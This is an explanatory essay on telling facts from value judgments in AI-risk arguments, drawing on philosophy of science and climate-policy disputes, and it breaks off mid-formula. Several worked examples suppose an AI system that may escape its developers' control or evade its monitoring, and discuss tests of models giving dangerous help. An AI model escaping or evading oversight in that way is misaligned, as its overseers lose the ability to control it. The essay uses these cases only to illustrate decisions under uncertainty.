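# Separating facts from value judgments in public arguments about AI risk

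## What an AI risk argument needs besides facts

Public arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) usually join two kinds of claim: claims about what AI systems do or will do, and claims about what people ought to do in response. To take such an argument apart is to write out every premise it needs, and to sort the premises that evidence can bear on from those that express a judgment about what matters. The distinction goes back at least to the eighteenth century, and people who advise governments on climate or disease run into it regularly. In arguments about AI it often goes unnoticed, as in this one:

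> AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction this century, so governments should pause its development.

The conclusion does not follow, even if the 10% is exactly right. For one thing, a pause has to lower the risk, and a pause that only moved the work to another country might not. That is a factual gap, and evidence could help to fill it. The argument also needs a premise about which risks are worth which benefits, and no amount of forecasting will supply that. With both written in, it runs:

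1. If development goes on, AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction this century.
2. A pause would make that chance much smaller.
3. No benefit of faster AI development is worth so large a chance of extinction.
4. So governments should pause AI development.

Suppose the first two lines stay the same, but a rival premise replaces the third: "Getting the benefits of AI sooner, such as cures for people who are ill today, is worth that chance." The conclusion is now that governments should not pause, even though the chance is still 10%. People can accept the rival premise without thinking extinction a small matter. They need only think that the benefits are enormous, or that the people who would die waiting for them count for a great deal.

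Some people with real influence over AI estimate a substantial risk of disaster and still choose to build it. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI could destroy humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024), and had by then raised $7.3 billion for the company. If the disaster does not happen, Amodei said, "it'll go not just fine, it'll go really, really great." A reader could not tell from the estimate alone whether Amodei builds AI or campaigns against it. Even a reader who also knew Amodei's job could not infer a value premise, such as that the risk is acceptable, because a person might think the risk too high and still build AI, believing that others would be less careful.

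### Who argues about existential risk

Existential risk from AI is the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of most of the future's potential value. The usual worry is about systems that outsmart people and that nobody has managed to "align" with human interests. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns in The Public's Radio's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* that time is running out to stop such a system. Schneier, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, places the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's founders, in the same camp.

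The "accelerationists" oppose them, wanting to expand AI's capabilities as fast as possible and regarding the safety concerns as overblown. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* places leading investors in OpenAI near this camp, who argue that slowing AI has its own drawbacks. Others want attention given to harms that are already happening. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whom Axios also quotes, counts misinformation, disruption of work, bias and loss of privacy among AI's catastrophic risks.

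By September 2026 these positions had multiplied. In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, McQue (2026) describes a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two sides. The positions do not follow party lines. Justen notes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren took the same side on an AI bill. People can evidently support the same policy from quite different premises.

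### From "is" to "ought"

The classic description of the missing step is in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of the Scottish philosopher David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume noticed that writers on morality would reason for a while about what is the case and then, without explanation, begin to say what ought to be. He wrote that this change "is imperceptible; but is, however, of the last consequence", meaning of the greatest importance, and he asked writers to give a reason for it. Philosophers now use the term "is–ought gap" to mean that no conclusion about what ought to be done follows from factual premises alone.

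Pigden argues in *Hume on Is and Ought* that the gap between "is" and "ought" is a point of logic. The conclusion of a valid inference cannot contain anything of substance that is missing from the premises, so an "ought" in the conclusion requires an "ought", or something equivalent, in the premises. The logician Arthur Prior pointed out trivial exceptions. For example, "this model failed its safety test" implies that either the model failed its safety test or its developer ought to withdraw it. But the "ought" is irrelevant to this inference, which would remain valid if any other words replaced it. The meanings of words can also support inferences that logic alone does not, such as from "Fritz is a bachelor" to "Fritz has no wife". Pigden thinks Hume left open whether some definition connects facts to morals in the same way. Anyone who relies on such a definition in an argument about AI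 still has to state it, so that others can decide whether they accept it.

The gap between "is" and "ought" doesn't show that moral views are mere feeling or that arguing about them is pointless, though people often take it to. On Pigden's reading, Hume himself believed in moral truths, which rest on facts about what people would approve of if they were informed and unbiased. Scholars still dispute which inferences Hume meant to rule out. Qu argues in *Laying Down Hume's Law* that he ruled out every form of inference from "is" to "ought", not only strict deduction. The narrower reading is enough for the argument about the pause, because the two-line version lacks a premise on either reading.

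### Weber's rule for scholars

The German sociologist Max Weber based a rule for people who speak as experts on this distinction. An empirical science, he wrote in *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* (1904), "cannot tell anyone what he should do". It can show which means will achieve a given end, what side effects they will have, and which other things people value would be lost. It can also test whether someone's aims are consistent. A researcher who followed Weber could estimate how far a pause would lower the risk of extinction and how many years it would add to the search for a drug. Whoever has to decide on the pause would then weigh the lower risk against the later drug.

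Weber denied that moral indifference had any connection with scientific objectivity. Contributors to the journal he helped edit could state their ideals if they told readers which standards they were judging by and made clear where they stopped investigating and started evaluating. He also denied that a compromise between the parties comes "even by a hair's breadth" closer to scientific truth than a radical position does. A proposal to slow AI development a little therefore needs a value premise as much as a proposal to halt it or let it continue.

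In his 1917 lecture *Science as a Vocation*, Weber gave a further reason for the rule. Students have to attend a course for the sake of their careers and sit silent while the lecturer talks, so a lecturer who presses a political position on them takes advantage of their required attendance and their silence. The same person may take sides openly in the press or at a public meeting, where others can answer back. Weber thought the most unfair method was "to let the facts speak for themselves". We can see why in the two-line argument, where a listener who hears an alarming number and then a demand fills in the premise between them and may never notice having agreed to it.

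Weber's demand for value neutrality has few supporters today, though Hammersley (2017) blames this largely on misreadings. Whether researchers can keep values out of the factual work itself is a separate dispute, and the duty to label a value judgment as one's own holds either way.

### Four terms

- An empirical premise is a claim about how the world is, was or will be, which evidence could in principle support or undermine. Example: "A pause in AI development would lower the risk of extinction." Forecasts count, however hard they are to test.
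- A value judgment is a claim about what is good, bad, permissible or worth its cost. Example: "Earlier cures are not worth a 10% chance of extinction."
- An unstated premise is one that an argument needs but its author does not say. Example: the premise about risks and benefits that the two-line argument leaves out.
- A mixed claim is an empirical claim in which at least one term is defined by a value judgment. Example: "This model is safe." Tests can show how often the model gives dangerous help, but somebody has to decide how often is too often.

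An unstated premise can be a factual claim rather than a value judgment. In an interview examined in *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can guarantee permanent control over a superintelligent AI. His argument depends on a purely factual claim he does not state, that no one has ever kept a complex piece of software free of bugs indefinitely.

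Speakers leave value judgments unsaid much more often than facts. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, which has many guests from technology and science. For 76% of the conclusions, the supporting argument had at least one unstated premise. Speakers left unsaid about 9% of their claims about present facts and 5% of their forecasts, but 42.5% of their value judgments and 39.7% of their definitions. These figures need some caution because the models inferred the unstated premises by assuming that each speaker was coherent, and human coders checked the arguments of only thirty speakers. Another reader would reconstruct some of the premises differently. Still, the difference is large, and Koçak and colleagues offer the believable explanation that speakers leave out what they take to be obvious.

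Some authors do state the value premise openly. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes Alex Flint's 2021 essay "AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists" as resting on four premises: highly capable AI is likely this century; rapid shifts in power have historically brought existential danger; profit-driven and uncoordinated deployment of AI increases the risk; and prudence demands precaution. The last premise is a value judgment, but a very general one. A reader could accept all four premises and still not know how much precaution to take, or what to give up for it.

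### How a decision combines probability and value

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, uses both factual and value premises. To evaluate an act, one lists its possible outcomes, multiplies the probability of each by its utility, a number for how good that outcome would be, and adds up the results. In symbols, EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), where A is the act and o runs over the outcomes. According to the theory, the rational choice is the act with the highest total.

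*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose that staying dry with an umbrella to carry is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella then scores 5, and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, taking it scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. The recommendation changes because the gaps between the values are different, even though the forecast and the order of preference among the outcomes are the same.

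The argument about the pause works the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that a pause would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 2% but delay the benefits of AI, and that extinction has a value of 0 and the benefits have a value of 100 if they arrive on time. Two people accept all of this and disagree only about how much the delay matters.

| | Chance of extinction | Chance of the benefits | Total if late benefits are worth 95 | Total if late benefits are worth 80 |
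|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go on | 10% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| Pause | 2% | 98% | 93.1 | 78.4 |

A person should favor the pause if they value the delayed benefits at more than about 92, on a scale where the same benefits without delay are worth 100, and oppose it if they value them at less. Someone concerned mainly with the generations that extinction would prevent will choose a figure close to 100, because a few years' delay matters very little compared with losing the whole future. The figure may be far lower for someone concerned mainly with patients alive today.

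The result depends just as much on facts. If a pause would cut the risk only from 10% to 9%, the pause's total for the first person drops to about 86, and that person too should want development to continue. So a single figure of 10% isn't enough even for the factual part of the argument, because the calculation needs the probability of extinction under each option.

Not everyone accepts that people should decide by adding up in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry, *Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), calls expected utility the prevailing theory but sets out four challenges to it: infinite values, goods that nobody can measure on one scale, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. All four arise in arguments about AI. A person who counts extinction as an infinite loss, for example, will accept any finite loss to reduce its probability even slightly. And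 two people who agree on every number in the table could still reach different decisions if one of them gives extra weight to the worst case, a disagreement that no evidence about AI will settle.

### Three faults that are easy to confuse

Critics who call an argument about AI "unscientific" or "just opinion" may mean any of three faults, and each needs a different fix.

Some arguments about AI risk rely on a hidden value premise. Suppose a speaker argues that AI will create more jobs than it destroys, so governments need not help the workers it displaces. The forecast may be sound, but the conclusion also needs the premise that a gain in the total excuses the losses of particular people. Many listeners would object to that premise if they heard it. The speaker can fix the omission by stating the premise, without retracting anything.

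Some arguments state a value premise openly but present it as a finding, as in "Research shows that a 10% risk of extinction is unacceptable." Research might establish that the risk is 10%, or that most people in a survey would refuse to bear it. But acceptable risk is the level of risk that a decision maker is willing to bear for a given benefit, and setting that level takes a value judgment. The speaker should present it as a value judgment and give reasons for it. Otherwise, as the philosopher Erik Angner points out in an essay on pandemic policy, disagreements that stem from different values start to look like disagreements about science, and people call for more data even though they aren't divided over data.

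Some factual claims are also simply wrong, and the remedy is to correct them. "Nobody who builds AI thinks it could destroy humanity" is false, as Amodei's estimate shows. Such an error is not evidence of the speaker's values. Hume describes a person who sees a fruit from a distance and mistakenly thinks it is delicious. He calls this a "mistake of fact", as opposed to a "mistake of right", and no sign of a bad character. People who argue about AI are often less careful, treating an opponent's low estimate of the risk as callousness or assuming that anyone willing to bear the risk cannot have understood the figures.

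Fixing one of these faults does not fix the others. If better forecasts lowered the estimate from 10% to 3%, the two-line argument would still lack a premise about how much the benefits are worth.

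## How far facts and values can be separated

Weber asked scholars to show where they stop investigating and start evaluating. This is possible only if they can investigate without evaluating, which many philosophers have doubted since the 1950s. These philosophers criticize the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should play no part in judging whether the evidence supports a scientific hypothesis.

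The value-free ideal excludes value judgments only from the step between evidence and conclusion. A researcher may still study AI-assisted cyberattacks because they are frightening, or refuse to run an experiment because it would harm the people in it. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, gives two reasons for wanting the ideal. The first is that in a democracy, legitimate institutions should set common goals, not a handful of experts. The second is that people's private decisions are less their own if the findings they rely on depend on someone else's moral judgments.

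### Rudner: how strong is strong enough?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought that the usual attacks on the ideal were weak. Scientists do choose their problems according to their interests, and they do have prejudices. But a defender can reply that the choice of problem comes before the science starts, and that prejudice is a failing to keep to a minimum. Rudner's own argument concerned the heart of the work:

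1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a value judgment.
5. So scientists make value judgments as part of their job.

We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison. We would need much weaker evidence to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Statisticians often accept a 5% or 1% risk of finding an effect that isn't there, but the data don't determine those figures. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's physicists had required before accepting the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had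 consciously asked themselves that question.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later named this problem inductive risk, meaning the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence.

### Jeffrey: report the probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that whether to accept a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be, and concluded that scientists should therefore neither accept nor reject hypotheses. Suppose tests make it probable, but not certain, that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor is deciding whether to inoculate a child with it, and a veterinarian is deciding whether to inoculate a pet monkey. The probability might be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis will give one of them the wrong answer. Always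 applying the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. The scientist should instead give both the same probability and let each of them decide.

The case also applies to AI. A government deciding whether to ban a model, a company deciding whether to add another filter and a school deciding whether to subscribe may all ask whether the model is dangerous, but no single yes or no answer can suit all three.

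Rudner anticipated this reply. He wrote that reporting a hypothesis's probability as 10% means accepting another hypothesis, that its probability is 10%. A forecaster who reports 10% after a week's work could have worked for another month, but decided that a week was enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he admitted that his view needed a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. He also admitted that it did not resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability. He allowed that such difficulties might defeat his own view, though they would not make Rudner's correct.

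Schurz, in *Hypothetical value judgements*, offers a more practical answer. If a scientist puts the risk of error at 5% and is 95% sure that it lies between 4% and 6%, a decision maker can use the middle figure or the two ends, and any further uncertainty about the range will make no practical difference. This is convincing when the range is narrow, but estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are seldom so precise. Amodei's alone ran from 10% to 25%. If the right decision would differ between 10% and 25%, an adviser who reports only one of those figures has made much the kind of choice that Rudner described.

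### The threshold rule

Jeffrey's doctor still has to turn a probability into a decision. The expected-utility reasoning in the argument about the pause gives a simple rule for doing so. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, and suppose the only options are to act against it or not. Let F be what people lose in a false alarm, when they act and there is no danger. Let M be the net harm that acting would have prevented, when the danger is real and they don't act. A correct decision counts as zero loss.

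| | Danger is real (probability p) | No danger (probability 1 − p) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | F | (1 − p) × F |
| Do not act | M | 0 | p × M |

Acting is better when its expected cost is lower, that is, when (1 − p) × F < p × M. Adding p × F to both sides gives F < p × (F + M), and dividing by F + M gives the rule:

**Act when p > F/(F + M).**

The threshold depends only on the ratio between how bad a missed danger is and how bad a false alarm is. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If a missed danger is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a missed danger, the threshold is 75%.

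As with the pause, the result also depends on facts. If a ban on an AI system would avert only half the damage, M falls from 9 to 4.5 and the threshold rises from 10% to about 18%.

Two people with the same evidence can therefore disagree about whether an AI danger is "established". Suppose Ana and Ben have read the same test results and agree that a new AI system has a 20% chance of escaping its developers' control. Ana thinks missing a real danger would be nine times as bad as delaying the system needlessly. Her threshold for justifying a delay is therefore 10%, and she calls the danger well enough established. Ben thinks the two mistakes would be equally bad, so his threshold is 50% and he calls the danger unproven. Each might accuse the other of ignoring the evidence, even though they agree on what it shows.

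New evidence could still lead the two to agree. If it put the probability of danger at 60%, both would delay the system, and at 5% neither would. But between 10% and 50% they will disagree, however good the tests become. They can't settle whether the danger is established until they say what decision it has to be established for, and how bad it would be to delay a safe system or release a dangerous one.

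### Douglas: judgments made before the result

Ana and Ben can divide the labor as Jeffrey proposed only if the 20% figure doesn't depend on other people's values. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that in many fields findings do depend on the researchers' values, because they face inductive risks long before they have a result. Her main example is research into whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer.

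Regulators relied heavily on a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed dioxin to rats. Pathologists have examined the liver slides from the study's female rats at least three times, first for the original study, then in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. They counted a different number of tumors each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify what they saw and settled it by majority vote. Counting every borderline growth as cancer may make dioxin look more dangerous than it is and lead to needless rules for industry, while counting none may leave the public exposed. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because the higher doses visibly damaged the liver.

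The meaning of the counts was also open to dispute. Rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in cancer, which might mean that small doses are safe. But each group had only 50 rats, too few to reveal an increase of one case in a hundred. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States. Researchers who test AI models face similar choices. They have to decide, for example, whether a vague answer to a question about weapons counts as dangerous help. When a minister reads that a model "fails 5% of the time", that figure already depends on many such decisions.

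Douglas writes that "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" remains a bad argument. She judges a value's influence by the role it plays, which is direct when the value serves as a reason for the conclusion itself and indirect when it only helps settle how much evidence to demand. According to *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science*, her 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* allowed values of any kind an indirect role, but held that moral and political values should rarely play a direct one at the heart of scientific reasoning. Values also have no role where a mistake is very unlikely or would matter to nobody outside the field.

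Better research can remove some of these choices. Schurz points out that the trade-off between false alarms and missed effects shrinks as samples grow. He imagines a study comparing 100 rats given dioxin with 100 others to find out whether dioxin raises the cancer rate by 15 percentage points. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, the study would miss an increase of that size about 15% of the time. With 2,000 rats in each group, both risks could fall far below 0.01%. But Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a two-year study of 200 rats. At that price per animal, the larger study would cost $60 million, and somebody would have to decide whether the answer was worth that much.

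Most philosophers of science have come to reject the value-free ideal as obsolete. Sikorski (2024) concedes this in *Values, Bias and Replicability* but defends the ideal by asking what is wrong with a study that favors its sponsor if values may influence which hypotheses scientists accept. Douglas allows values to be used indirectly, but not in place of evidence. She can therefore condemn a company that buries unwelcome results, since it puts its wishes in place of evidence. It is harder for her to condemn one that openly demands overwhelming proof of harm because it fears needless regulation, since that company uses its values only indirectly. Her distinction rules out wishful thinking, but it doesn't settle whose losses should count, which is a political question.

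### Betz and Pielke: say less, or say it separately

Betz accepts that scientists can't avoid value judgments if they must choose under uncertainty between plain hypotheses, such as "dioxin causes cancer" and "dioxin does not cause cancer", but he denies that they have to choose. They can give a range, say only that an outcome is possible, or make the finding conditional, as in "If one accepts this rate of error, then the data show an effect." Pathologists who disagree about borderline slides could report the result twice, once counting all of those slides as cancers and once counting none.

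Douglas gave an answer similar to Rudner's in her 2009 book, writing that even a statement of uncertainty requires a judgment that it is accurate enough. Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the fact that coal burns or plutonium is toxic. Some doubt will remain, but no more than people ignore every day when they rely on such facts.

Betz is right that such claims exist, but they can be too weak to use. "It is possible that AI will cause human extinction" is hard to dispute, but it is compatible with a chance of one in a million or one in two, so Ana and Ben could not compare it with their thresholds. Betz thinks that mere possibilities can still guide policy, for instance through worst-case reasoning. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, doubts that anyone could work out a sensible mix of policies from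 near-certainties alone, or hedge all the small decisions that Douglas describes. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concludes that people who advise governments have to make value judgments for practical reasons, whatever may be true of pure research. Betz concedes that scientists may lack the time or the ability to find every uncertainty, and he treats value-free science as something to come close to.

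Roger Pielke Jr. makes a different criticism of Douglas in *The Myth of Objective Scientists* (2011), a review of her 2009 book for the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. The book describes an imaginary air pollutant that is correlated with deaths from respiratory disease, though nobody has shown that it causes them. Douglas writes that if the pollutant would be cheap to control, a scientist may responsibly acknowledge the uncertainties and suggest that the evidence is enough to support the claim that it contributes to respiratory failure. Pielke objects that this lets the merits of an action decide how scientists read the evidence. He also asks what the scientist should say when controls are expensive and some groups would lose out.

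In the threshold rule, cheap controls make F small, which lowers the probability at which it makes sense to act, but they don't change p, the probability that the pollutant kills. A scientist who says that the evidence is "sufficient" has combined p with the threshold, so a listener who thinks the controls are expensive cannot recover the probability and decide differently. It would be better to say, "We think it more likely than not that the pollutant contributes to these deaths, and controls are cheap enough to be worth having even if we are wrong." Pielke would have policymakers ask narrower questions, such as what is known about the health effects at each concentration. Scientists may still argue for action on weak evidence, he writes, as long as they are explicit that they are doing so.

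### Conditional advice and honest ranges

Schurz has a method for giving useful advice without choosing the values behind it. The advice takes the form "if you accept this aim, then you should take this measure," which he calls a hypothetical value judgment. The person who will use the advice supplies the aim, a division of labor that comes from Weber.

Schurz's example is the earthquake that killed more than 300 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in April 2009. In 2012 a court sentenced six earthquake experts and a government official to prison because they had given the all-clear beforehand. The experts said they had only described the recent tremors as within the normal range, and in 2014 the courts acquitted them and convicted only the official. Schurz argues that the case shows why scientists should not decide for other people how much risk is acceptable. A mother with small children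 might leave home at a level of risk that a farmer with animals to feed would accept.

If the chance of a serious earthquake were 5%, Schurz would have the experts tell residents that they should leave if they think being at home during one would be more than 20 times as bad as a temporary evacuation. This is equivalent to the threshold rule. Leaving does 1 unit of harm whether or not the earthquake comes, and staying does 20 if it does. A false alarm therefore does 1 unit more harm than staying would have, and a missed danger does 19 more than leaving would have, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%.

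Advice of this kind still needs a probability, and the evidence may not supply one. The economist Charles Manski has worked on this problem for decades. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) criticizes Rudner, Hempel and others for treating accepting or rejecting a hypothesis as the only options. When the data fit several hypotheses, researchers can report everything that remains possible. Economists call this partial identification. The data and some believable assumptions narrow an unknown quantity to a range, but not to a single value.

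Missing data are the simplest case. Suppose testers send 1,000 dangerous requests to an AI model. They can judge 900 of the answers and find that 45 of these give real help, but the other 100 are too garbled or too technical to assess. The model gave dangerous help 4.5% of the time if none of those 100 answers was dangerous, and 14.5% of the time if all of them were. Many researchers would report 5%, which is 45 out of 900. That figure is correct only if the unjudged answers were dangerous at the same rate as the others, but the most technical answers may well be the most dangerous.

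Researchers can narrow an estimated range by assuming more. In an example of Manski's, three doctors' records give ranges of 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100% for their patients' chance of survival. If all three groups have the same chance, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. But this narrower range is only as believable as the assumption that the groups are alike. Stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

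A range of probabilities can leave a decision open. If the chance of losing control of the AI system were between 5% and 30%, Ben would not delay it, because the whole range is below his threshold of 50%. Ana's threshold of 10% falls inside the range. One criterion Manski favors for such cases is minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a missed danger as a loss of 9. Delay compares worst at 5%, where its expected loss is 0.95 and that of going ahead is 0.45, a shortfall of 0.5. Going ahead compares worst at 30%, where its expected loss is 2.7 and that of delay is 0.7, a shortfall of 2. By this criterion, Ana should delay. She could instead use the middle of the range or guard against the worst possible outcome, and the choice among these criteria, as with the pause, is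 not a factual one.

### Putnam: words that describe and judge

The arguments so far have been about the risk of error, but the philosopher Hilary Putnam's *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) raises a problem about language. Some words, such as "cruel" and "reckless", describe and evaluate at the same time. Philosophers call them thick concepts, and Putnam argued that nobody can divide them into a factual part and an evaluative part. If he is right, hedging will not make science value-free. For example, "There is a 20% chance that the company was reckless" is still partly a moral statement, even though it is careful about uncertainty.

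Schurz borrows a reply from the moral philosopher R. M. Hare, who held that speakers can always separate description from evaluation if they are willing to. "The company was reckless to release the model" might become "The company released the model knowing that it had failed a safety test" and "It should not have done so." A person who thinks the release was justified can accept the first statement and reject the second. The separation will rarely be perfect. People may disagree about how much the company had to know to count as reckless, and their answers will depend partly on what they would blame it for. Even so, they can see whether they disagree about what the company did or about how to judge it.

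Values also affect which facts people collect, a problem that Hare's reply doesn't address and that rewording can't fix. Carrier describes how, between 1970 and 2000, medical researchers mostly regarded the lack of estrogen in menopause as an illness and paid little attention to social factors. A rival approach treated menopause as a normal stage of life, like puberty. Restating the older findings in neutral words would not supply the studies that researchers had neglected to do. Similarly, a neutrally worded report on an AI system will contain no information about harms that nobody thought worth testing for.

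The distinction can be useful without being sharp, so neither difficulty is a reason to give it up. Carrier makes a similar point about the boundary between social values and the values internal to science, such as precision. That boundary is fuzzy, but the search for the Higgs boson clearly aimed at knowledge, and the development of colored LEDs was clearly meant to be useful. Facts and values also have clear cases. "The model gave dangerous help 45 times" is a description, and "Nobody should have to bear that risk" is a value judgment. Those two are still easy to tell apart even though there are also what the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls mixed claims, such as "The model is safe".

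### Making the values visible

The two sides disagree less about what scientists should do than about what to call it. Rudner himself thought that objectivity required scientists to be precise about the value judgments they make, and Pielke asks for "value-transparent" science instead of value-free science. Carrier thinks advisers can respect most of the ideal by making their advice explicitly conditional on a value without promoting that value. Stamenkovic (2023), in *Straightening the 'Value-Laden Turn'*, argues for minimizing, but not excluding, the influence of outside values when scientists accept or reject claims. Some influence will remain under any procedure. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, maintain that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

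For a report on an AI system, this means publishing the judgments along with the result. Suppose the testers put the chance that the system can evade its monitoring at 5% if the ambiguous test runs were harmless and at 30% if they were not. They could then add that at 5%, delaying the release makes sense for anyone who thinks a missed danger is more than 19 times as bad as a needless delay, and that at 30%, the threshold falls to about 2.3 times. A reader who puts the ratio at 50 should favor delay whether or not the ambiguous runs were harmless, and one who puts it at 2 should favor release either way. Only readers whose ratio falls between 2.3 and 19 need to know whether those runs were harmless, and more testing might settle that.

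## What climate policy showed about hidden value judgments

Governments have argued about climate change for more than thirty years, and their disputes show what happens when nobody labels the value judgment behind a number or a date. In several of the best-known disputes, the two sides accepted much the same climate science but reached opposite conclusions.

### When warming becomes "dangerous"

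The 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) commits governments to stabilizing greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference with the climate system" (Article 2, *Full Text of the Convention*). The article does not give a temperature, although the goal sounds like something a laboratory could measure. It does say that ecosystems should have time to adapt, food production should be secure, and economic development should be able to continue.

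The word "dangerous" makes the goal a mixed claim, and the scientists who advised governments were open about this. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, wrote in its synthesis report *Climate Change 2001* that the sciences can provide essential evidence for deciding what is dangerous, but such decisions "are value judgments determined through socio-political processes". Its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) added that the answer would change with social values and political priorities as well as with scientific knowledge.

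*Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, a history of the clause, gives a range of 1 to 4°C for proposed limits on warming, depending on which effect of climate change is taken as the example of danger. Someone who wants to save coral reefs needs a lower limit than someone who wants to keep a major ocean current from shutting down. Research can show what each limit would achieve. For example, the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming projected that coral reefs would decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. Deciding how much people should give up to keep the reefs also requires a value judgment.

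Politicians came to describe the 2°C limit as a scientific result. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, world leaders recognized "the scientific view" that warming "should be below 2 degrees Celsius". The accord presented a "should" as part of a scientific finding, which is the step from "is" to "ought" that Hume complained about. Small island states at the same conference wanted 1.5°C. They were relying on the same science but had more to lose from rising seas. *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (Knutti et al., 2016) pointed out that no scientific assessment had clearly justified 2°C as a safe level, and that science alone could not do so.

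A negotiated target can still be a good one, because it gives governments something to plan for. The 2015 Paris Agreement, which aims for "well below" 2°C and for 1.5°C if possible, is a compromise among countries with different interests. Crediting the compromise to scientists does harm, because people who think the target is too strict then seem able to object only by attacking the science. Scientists also end up defending a political choice as if it were a measurement.

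### "Twelve years left"

The same 2018 report led to one of the best-known deadlines in climate politics. In its computer-modeled pathways that hold warming to 1.5°C with little or no temporary overshoot, the world's net carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reach zero around 2050. This finding is conditional, much like the hypothetical value judgments that Schurz recommends. If people want to stay within 1.5°C, emissions have to fall about that fast.

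The Guardian's headline was "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". In January 2019 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of the US Congress, said that the world would end in 12 years "if we don't address climate change", though she later said she hadn't meant it literally. By then people had dropped the original condition and were describing a milestone on the way to a target as the date of a disaster.

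The date depends heavily on the aim. In the report's pathways with a good chance of staying below 2°C, emissions fell by about 25% by 2030 and reached net zero around 2070. The pathways also depend on factual assumptions, such as how much carbon dioxide people will later remove from the air. The year 2030 was a convenient milestone partly because most countries' Paris pledges ran to that year, and the report did not predict a catastrophe then.

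Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who wanted strong action. In a 2019 article for *The Conversation*, Myles Allen, a climate scientist who helped lead the writing of the report, asked protesters to stop saying that something globally bad would happen in 2030. Allen wrote that harm was already happening and every half degree mattered, but that the IPCC had not identified 1.5°C as the point where disaster would begin. In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, Asayama and colleagues (2019) worried about what the public would think when the date passed and the world was still there, and called on the IPCC to challenge the deadline openly.

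An accurate climate deadline includes the goal it serves: "To keep warming to 1.5°C, the world has to cut carbon dioxide emissions by almost half by 2030." Anyone who would settle for 2°C, or who thinks 1.5°C is already too much, can then see where they disagree. Campaigners can reply that a date gets attention and a conditional doesn't, which may be true, but stating the goal adds only a few words. A warning that "we have five years to get AI right" similarly needs to say what has to happen within five years and what that would prevent.

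### What a distant loss is worth today

Economists have had the same trouble with the discount rate, a number most of the public never sees. Cutting emissions costs money now and prevents damage decades or centuries later. To compare the two, economists shrink future gains and losses by this yearly percentage. A small change in the rate greatly changes how much they count damage a century away.

The usual starting point is a formula named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

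**r = δ + ηg**

- r is the discount rate.
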